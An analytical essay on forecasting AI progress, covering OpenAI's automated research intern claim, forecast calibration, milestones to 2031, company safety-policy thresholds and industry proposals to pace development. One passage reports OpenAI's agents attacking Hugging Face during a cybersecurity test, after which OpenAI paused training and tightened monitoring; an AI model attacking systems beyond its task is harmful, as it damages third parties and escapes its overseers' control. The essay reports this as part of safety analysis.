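In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified tasks, some of which would take a person days.

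The definition has no required success rate, so it is easy to meet. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result. OpenAI reports that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. If the success curve for October extends to longer tasks, agents would complete only about 17% of three-day tasks without help. OpenAI's claim is defensible because an intern can need frequent help, but meeting the definition is weak evidence that the agents are reliable.

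The 2028 goal is much harder. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that would set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision. In August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of the work OpenAI's researchers gave to agents. OpenAI reports "strong progress" toward the goal, but it also says it would slow or stop development if it could not make its systems safe enough, and it paused some training for two weeks in the summer. A missed date could therefore mean that the technology fell short or that the company chose to slow or stop development.

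Anthropic predicted an even earlier date, with powerful AI arriving by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made that prediction precise enough to test, then gave it about a 6% chance. Todd thinks company leaders have been only slightly too optimistic, and suggests reading their "six months" as 6 to 18 months.

### What a short track record can show

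Tallies of famous predictions can look much worse than this. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five predictions by September, and only one had come true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site covers the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be extreme. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would run from under 1% to 72%.

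More questions help less than one might expect if their outcomes move together. If n outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. Ten benchmark forecasts with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. Todd's two large misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, are probably close to a single miss, because reinforcement learning with automatic checking improved models at both mathematics and programming.

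Correlation also makes it harder to tell bad luck from overconfidence. Suppose someone gives ten ranges, each with an 80% chance of containing the result. If the outcomes are independent, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss five or more only about 3% of the time, so that many misses would be good evidence that the ranges were too narrow. But if all ten depend on the same surprise, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss all of them one time in five.

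Agreement between forecasters has the same weakness, because they read the same charts and each other's work. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland both moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, as FutureSearch describes. Also in 2026, Redwood Research raised its estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. When forecasters all respond to the same few models from the same few companies, their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be.

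Long-range forecasts are even harder to score. In 2020, Cotra estimated how much compute AGI might need and when developers could afford it, and her forecast centered on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that her main premises, including the importance of compute, held up well, but that her date was about 20 years too late. AGI as she meant it has not arrived, so this conclusion is based on comparing her forecast with newer ones.

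Nearly all the forecasts scored here concern 2025 and 2026, when AI improved unusually fast, so anyone who habitually predicts fast progress scores well. The errors are still a reason to distrust the panel's expectation that AI won't be able to do 8-hour tasks until 2030, because forecasters underestimated progress on similar questions. They are much weaker evidence against a median forecast of 2050 for AI that beats excellent professionals in every office job, because that milestone depends on the kinds of work that current tests measure worst.

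## Milestones through 2031 and possible turning points

Forecasts are easier to check when they refer to a milestone, meaning an event or measured value that people define in advance and can look up on a stated date. Partly because OpenAI's definition of a research intern included no success rate, the company could announce in September 2026 that it had built one.

### What makes a milestone useful

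A milestone should be defined clearly enough to leave little dispute about whether it was reached. Its source should also be public, which rules out most of the evidence behind METR's judgment of Anthropic. Developers shouldn't be able to reach the milestone by training for it. Global chip sales meet this last criterion better than a model's time horizon, which practice on cybersecurity contests could raise.

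The chance of reaching the milestone should also differ greatly between fast and slow progress. Under Bayes' rule,

odds of fast progress afterward = odds beforehand × P(result if fast) / P(result if slow)

Suppose a forecaster thinks time horizons are equally likely to double every 131 days or every 7 months. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, horizons would reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work, in July 2027 at the faster rate and in April 2028 at the slower one. Allowing for noise, the forecaster puts the chance of a 167-hour horizon by the end of 2027 at 80% under the faster rate and 20% under the slower one. Since that result is four times as likely under the faster rate, seeing it should raise the forecaster's confidence in that rate from 50% to 80%. If no model reaches 167 hours by then, that confidence should fall to 20%.

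With a deadline at the end of 2031, the chance of success might be 98% at the faster rate and 90% at the slower one. Success would raise confidence in the faster rate only from 50% to 52%. Failure would lower it to 17%, but failure is unlikely at either rate. Deadlines in 2027 and 2028 are therefore much better for telling the two rates apart.

### A month or a year of work

The time from 16 hours to a longer horizon is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target / 16).

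| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a work month) | 3.4 | 24 months, April 2028 | 15 months, July 2027 |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 7.0 | 49 months, May 2030 | 30 months, October 2028 |

If the true horizon in April was only 8 hours, every date comes one doubling time later. But progress may be ahead of even the faster, 131-day path. That path reaches about 36 hours in mid-September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra's ECI score implied a horizon of 55 to 80 hours, although converting ECI scores to horizons is an extrapolation.

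Nobody can check either path with the tasks behind the 16-hour figure, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Confirming a 167-hour horizon would require many tasks of about that length and some much longer ones that models still fail. Having four people attempt each of 30 tasks lasting 167 hours would take about 20,000 hours of work and cost $3 million at $150 an hour. The same test with 2,000-hour tasks would cost $36 million. Each attempt would also take a year, during which the horizon would grow about sevenfold at the faster rate.

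Testers could save most of that money by using finished projects whose owners recorded how many hours the work took. The projects would have to be private, since a model may have seen public ones in training. In the meantime, people can only imagine working with such systems. METR described a tabletop exercise in March 2026 in which its researchers pretended to have AI with a horizon of about 200 hours.

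### Ten measures to follow

The next table extends current trends to the end of 2031 where that makes sense, and otherwise gives an earlier date. Epoch AI publishes regular updates for the training, chip, data center and ECI rows. The figure for current chip sales is an extrapolation from 2025 sales.

| Measure | Now | If the trend holds | Sign of faster progress | Sign of slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
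| Largest training run | at least 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | about 3,000× larger | above 8,000× | below 500× |
| AI chips sold per quarter | about 11 million H100-equivalents | 1.1 billion (100×) | above 2 billion | below 200 million |
| Largest data center | 1.5 million H100-equivalents | 570 million | above 1 billion | below 70 million |
| Top ECI score | about 169 | about 239 | above 270 | below 200 |
| 50% time horizon | 16 hours (April 2026) | 2,000 hours between October 2028 and May 2030 | 2,000 hours before October 2028 | 2,000 hours after May 2030 |
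| OpenAI agents' success at research tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 35% | 90% by early 2028 | 90% by mid-2027 | below 90% at the end of 2029 |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | more than half by mid-2027 | full autonomy in one area by the end of 2027 | below half at the end of 2028 |
| Pace of frontier progress relative to the period before October 2025 | 1.4× | 1.4× | 2× for a full year | back to 1× |
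| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $108 billion | $1 trillion by autumn 2028 | $1 trillion by the end of 2027 | $1 trillion after 2030 |
| US economic growth | 2.2% a year | no trend yet | above 5% for a full year | below 2.5% in every year |

The slow value for the ECI assumes 6 points a year, the rate before reasoning models. The slow value for training compute assumes that leading developers can no longer increase their share of the world's chips. The date for OpenAI's agents comes from extending the trend in the logarithm of their odds of success, which rose steeply between March and October 2026. This trend is based on only two measurements, so the date could easily be off by a year.

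Of these trends, revenue growth will have to slow before the end of 2031 unless the economy grows enormously. If revenue tripled every year until then, the two companies would take in about $36 trillion a year, close to a third of the world's current economic output. A forecaster would learn more from checking whether revenue reaches $1 trillion in 2028 than from extending the trend to 2031.

The table also includes some measures that companies control. OpenAI and Anthropic choose which tasks enter their internal figures and could change the definitions. They have much less control over audited revenue or national output, but those depend on many things besides AI. By the end of 2028, the top ECI score should be about 197 if it keeps rising at the recent rate and 181 at the old one, a difference several times the usual margin of error.

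### Thresholds in company policies

Three leading developers have written milestones for automated AI research into their own safety policies.

| Company | Acceleration of progress | Automation of research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2× the previous pace, plausibly because of AI | could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost |
| Google DeepMind | "substantially" faster than historical rates | could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at about the same cost |
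| OpenAI | 5× the pace of 2024, for several months | a superhuman research scientist |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has the most detailed definition. Progress counts as "dramatic acceleration" if it is twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

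Anthropic illustrates the rule with an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow 3× a year, so effective compute grows 9×. Doubling the rate of progress would then mean growth of 81× a year, not 18×. At the rates estimated earlier, 5× for compute and 3× for algorithmic efficiency, effective compute would have to grow 225× in a year instead of 15×.

Whether Anthropic has crossed this line depends on the policy's wording as well as the data. METR's best estimate is an acceleration of 1.9×, just below 2×. Its confidence interval implies about a 40% chance that the true value is above 2×, if the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale. The policy requires the fastest sustained pace as the baseline, while METR's baseline begins in March 2024. If Anthropic had earlier progressed 20% faster than METR's baseline over three generations, the acceleration would be only 1.6×.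 According to Infobae, METR also cautions that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement.

Those are good reasons for Anthropic to say it has not clearly observed a doubling. But the policy also applies if Anthropic expects one, and its estimates have been rising. According to thezvi, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5× about six weeks before METR's report. The next two estimates were 1.7× and 1.9×. To say it doesn't expect a doubling, Anthropic would have to explain why the rise should stop just short of the threshold. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish promised in early November that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

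Crossing the line wouldn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its plans for that point include ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development work, and risk reports that outsiders review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but doesn't commit to following them alone. The acceleration test matters because AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In May, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because its argument didn't account for how large that speedup could be.

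Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives no number for "substantially", so outsiders can't tell when Google has reached that level. The framework recommends tighter protection of the model at that level and even stricter protection once AI can replace a research team. Google also requires a formal safety case before it releases such a model or uses it internally for high-risk work, but not before it develops it further.

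OpenAI's threshold is numerical but much higher. The frontier has recently advanced by 14 ECI points a year, so doubling that rate would mean 28 points a year and a fivefold acceleration would mean 70. Four months at the fivefold pace would add 23 points, about the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this threshold is too permissive, and that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months "several" means. It proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon reaches two months. If that means 333 working hours, the extrapolated dates are November 2027 and November 2028. The proposal is clearer than OpenAI's rule, but applying it would require long tasks that METR doesn't yet have.

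A threshold can affect development before anyone proves that a model has crossed it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Several safety experts told Fortune that the models appeared to have reached the "Critical" level of danger (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during development, even for a model the company does not plan to release. In August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming Astra model and tightened its controls. If Anthropic applied the same standard of proof, it would already have to treat dramatic acceleration as possible, because METR's interval extends to 2.8×.

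### A test for turning points

A turning point is a lasting change in the rate of progress, but a single impressive model can look like one for months. Suppose the ECI normally rises 14 points a year, and one model lifts it 7 points above that trend before the old rate resumes. Six months later, the index has gained 14 points, the same as if the rate had doubled to 28 points a year. After a year, it has gained 21 points, compared with 28 if the rate had doubled, and that difference exceeds the usual margin of error.

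A reasonable test for a turning point is that the change lasts at least a year and appears in several measures that don't share tasks or come from the same company. The change must also be larger than we would expect from faster growth in compute and spending. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 comes close to passing, although developers were rapidly increasing the compute they used for reinforcement learning at the time.

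### Coding agents in November 2025

Many programmers noticed an abrupt change when Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came out. Willison (2026) collected their accounts. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". The data scientist Max Woolf, previously a skeptic, found the new models an order of magnitude better than those released a few months earlier. The writer Paul Ford, who once ran a software firm, used an agent to convert a friend's large dataset and estimated that his firm would have charged $350,000 for the job.

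These people know the work well, but they chose their own projects, and people tend to publish their successes. Other evidence confirms that agents became much more popular. According to Anthropic, coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a fraction of GitHub projects as in late 2025. In METR's second productivity trial, programmers were reluctant to give up AI. METR attributes this mainly to higher expectations of AI, although it had also cut their pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

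Public tests show no comparable break. The record on SWE-bench Verified rose from 77.2% in early fall to about 81% at the end of the year. Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, METR's time horizon grew at a rate of one doubling about every six months, slower than the trend since 2023. The top ECI score was also close to its existing trend line.

Willison's own explanation fits both kinds of evidence. He thinks the models improved by an ordinary amount, but enough to cross a threshold where many harder problems became practical. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that gets 98% of steps right finishes 13% of such projects, while one that gets 99.5% right finishes 61%. Most users would abandon the first agent and rely heavily on the second.

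November 2025 was a turning point in how programmers work, though not in the overall rate of AI progress, and the change has lasted a year. The best evidence for a larger change in ability comes from internal Anthropic figures that nobody outside the company has checked. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged*, the success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

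### The speed-up of 2026

The case for 2026 is stronger because scores, pretraining loss and discoveries all moved in the same direction. But most of those measures come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so they are less independent than they look.

Revenue is also weak confirmation. Todd points out that OpenAI has been growing 3× to 4× a year and Anthropic about 10×, so their combined growth rises as Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total. If one company starts with $9 billion and grows 3× a year while another starts with $1 billion and grows 10×, their combined revenue grows 3.7× in the first year, 4.9× in the second and 6.9× in the third, although neither company has sped up. The actual combined growth rate has risen in much the same way since 2024.

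Changes in inputs are harder to rule out for individual models. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, considers whether an unusually large training run caused the model's jump in performance. If so, progress should return to a slower pace with later models. Its guess for the run's size is about 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be roughly on the industry's long-term trend but could still be above Anthropic's own. That guess is doubtful, since Anthropic later disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than a tenth as much compute.

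METR is confident that growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez argues that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. That argument relies heavily on models the public can't use. As thezvi concedes, someone looking only at public models could describe Mythos as a single step up with no change in the rate afterward. The three unreleased models in METR's data make that description hard to defend.

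The 2026 speed-up is the best candidate for a turning point, but it hasn't yet passed the test. At Anthropic, it has lasted a year and exceeds what training compute explains. Elsewhere, it is smaller and more recent. The top public ECI score should help show whether it is a turning point by the end of 2027. From GPT-6 Astra's 166, the score would reach about 180 by then at the 2025 rate, or about 188 at the rate since.

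### What could be the next turning point?

AI research without human direction is the most consequential possible turning point, because it could speed up every other kind of progress. Anthropic now tracks progress toward it on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a brief instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, with none at AL5. According to thezvi, Todd extrapolates from this that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that the research will perhaps be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

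AI could lead a large share of research work without speeding up progress much. If the 26% that AI leads took no human time, researchers could spend 1.35 times as long on each remaining task. At 90%, the factor would be 10, but a shortage of compute for experiments could still slow them down. A more convincing milestone would be a new frontier model for which AI chose the experiments and the training recipe, while people decided only the budget and safety rules. It would count as a turning point only if a year of faster progress followed at more than one company.

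AI models that learned on the job could gain skills between training runs. Developers normally stop adjusting a model's parameters before release, so a model that has worked on a project for a month has learned nothing permanently. It can keep notes, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can condense its earlier work to continue a task that would otherwise exceed its memory. But condensing loses details, and neither method improves the model's underlying skill.

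A company could test for real learning by giving the same new tasks to a model that has spent six months there and to a fresh copy with access to the same files. If an expert who knows a project works ten times as fast as a capable newcomer, closing that gap would equal 3.3 doublings of the time horizon on familiar work. This gain might not show up at all on METR's tests, where every task is new.

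AI-invented training methods would be easier to verify because another laboratory could repeat them. A suitable milestone is an AI-proposed method that cuts the compute needed to train a frontier model tenfold, which equals 2.1 years of efficiency gains at the usual 3× a year. People may already have found gains that large, since Magic reports a 50-fold advantage over DeepSeek's recipe. One such invention would be a one-time jump, so a turning point would require AI to produce them steadily.

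Present evidence on this is mixed. In a recurring Anthropic test in which models rewrite training code to run faster, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. But speeding up an existing program is different from inventing a better way to train, and METR found that models improved the already heavily optimized NanoGPT speedrun by only about 1%. METR has also begun recording which contributions to the speedrun come from people and which from agents, and frontier developers would need to keep the same kind of record.

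General-purpose robots would extend AI to physical work, which none of the ten measures covers directly. A useful milestone would be a robot that works for a month in buildings it has never operated in, on chores its developers didn't choose, with independent testers recording every time a person has to help. Reliability could matter more than the robot's price. A $30,000 robot that lasts 10,000 hours costs $3 an hour before power and repairs. Ten minutes of remote help per hour, at a wage of $30 an hour, adds $5.

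Such robots would probably change the economy before they changed the pace of AI research. If they could build power plants and chip factories, they might eventually loosen the limits on computing power, but factories would first have to produce the robots in large numbers. A demonstration in 2029, for example, might have little effect on chip sales by 2031.

Hassabis's test of originality is whether an AI could work out general relativity from what people knew in 1911. Its great advantage is that everyone knows what success looks like, but this also means the people running it could easily give hints, perhaps just by asking about gravity and the geometry of space. They would also have to exclude every later text, including modern introductions to old books, and train a capable model on far less writing than developers normally use.

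The number of attempts matters too. If a model produced 100,000 theories and a physicist recognized Einstein's among them, the physicist would have done the hardest part. The model should have to select its own best theory before anyone grades it. Passing would be strong evidence that AI can make a fundamental discovery, but not much evidence about whether progress was speeding up. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the shortage of old text might have caused it.

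### Funding collapses and agreements to slow down

Some turning points would slow progress. A funding collapse would show up first in spending and chip orders, and only later in models. Suppose chip sales grow 2.5-fold in 2027, then fall by half and stay at that level through 2031. The world's stock of AI chips would grow less than sixfold over those five years, compared with about 100-fold on the present trend. Developers would still have more chips than today, and falling prices could keep giving customers more for their money.

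An agreement to pace development could slow the arrival of new models while chip sales kept rising. The idea gained support inside the industry in the summer of 2026. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political means of slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together.

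OpenAI voluntarily paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In mid-August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. If a company's computing capacity grows 2.5× a year, adding 20% to the cost of all its computing would cause a one-time delay of less than two and a half months.

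In September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed going much further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing role in building its successors. He wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier company, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed only to letting in the evaluators. Amodei believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers use the time for safety research.

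The closer those levels are, the more development would have to slow to delay them by a year. If a level is 70 ECI points away, or five years at the present rate, a one-year delay means slowing from 14 points a year to about 12. If it is only 14 points away, the same delay means cutting the rate in half. An agreement in 2027 could therefore be much milder than one reached shortly before a level is due.

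The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* quotes an analyst who saw a commercial motive, since a reputation for safety would help Anthropic's share sale. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government help and that compliance abroad would be hard to verify. In June, Anthropic had said that it would slow or pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same.

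Pacing would also make public milestones harder to interpret. If a company held back a more capable model for a year of safety work, the top public ECI score would level off while the company's internal capabilities kept growing. Outside evaluators could report the scores of unreleased models and record whether a company missed a milestone because its methods failed, its money ran out or it chose to wait.
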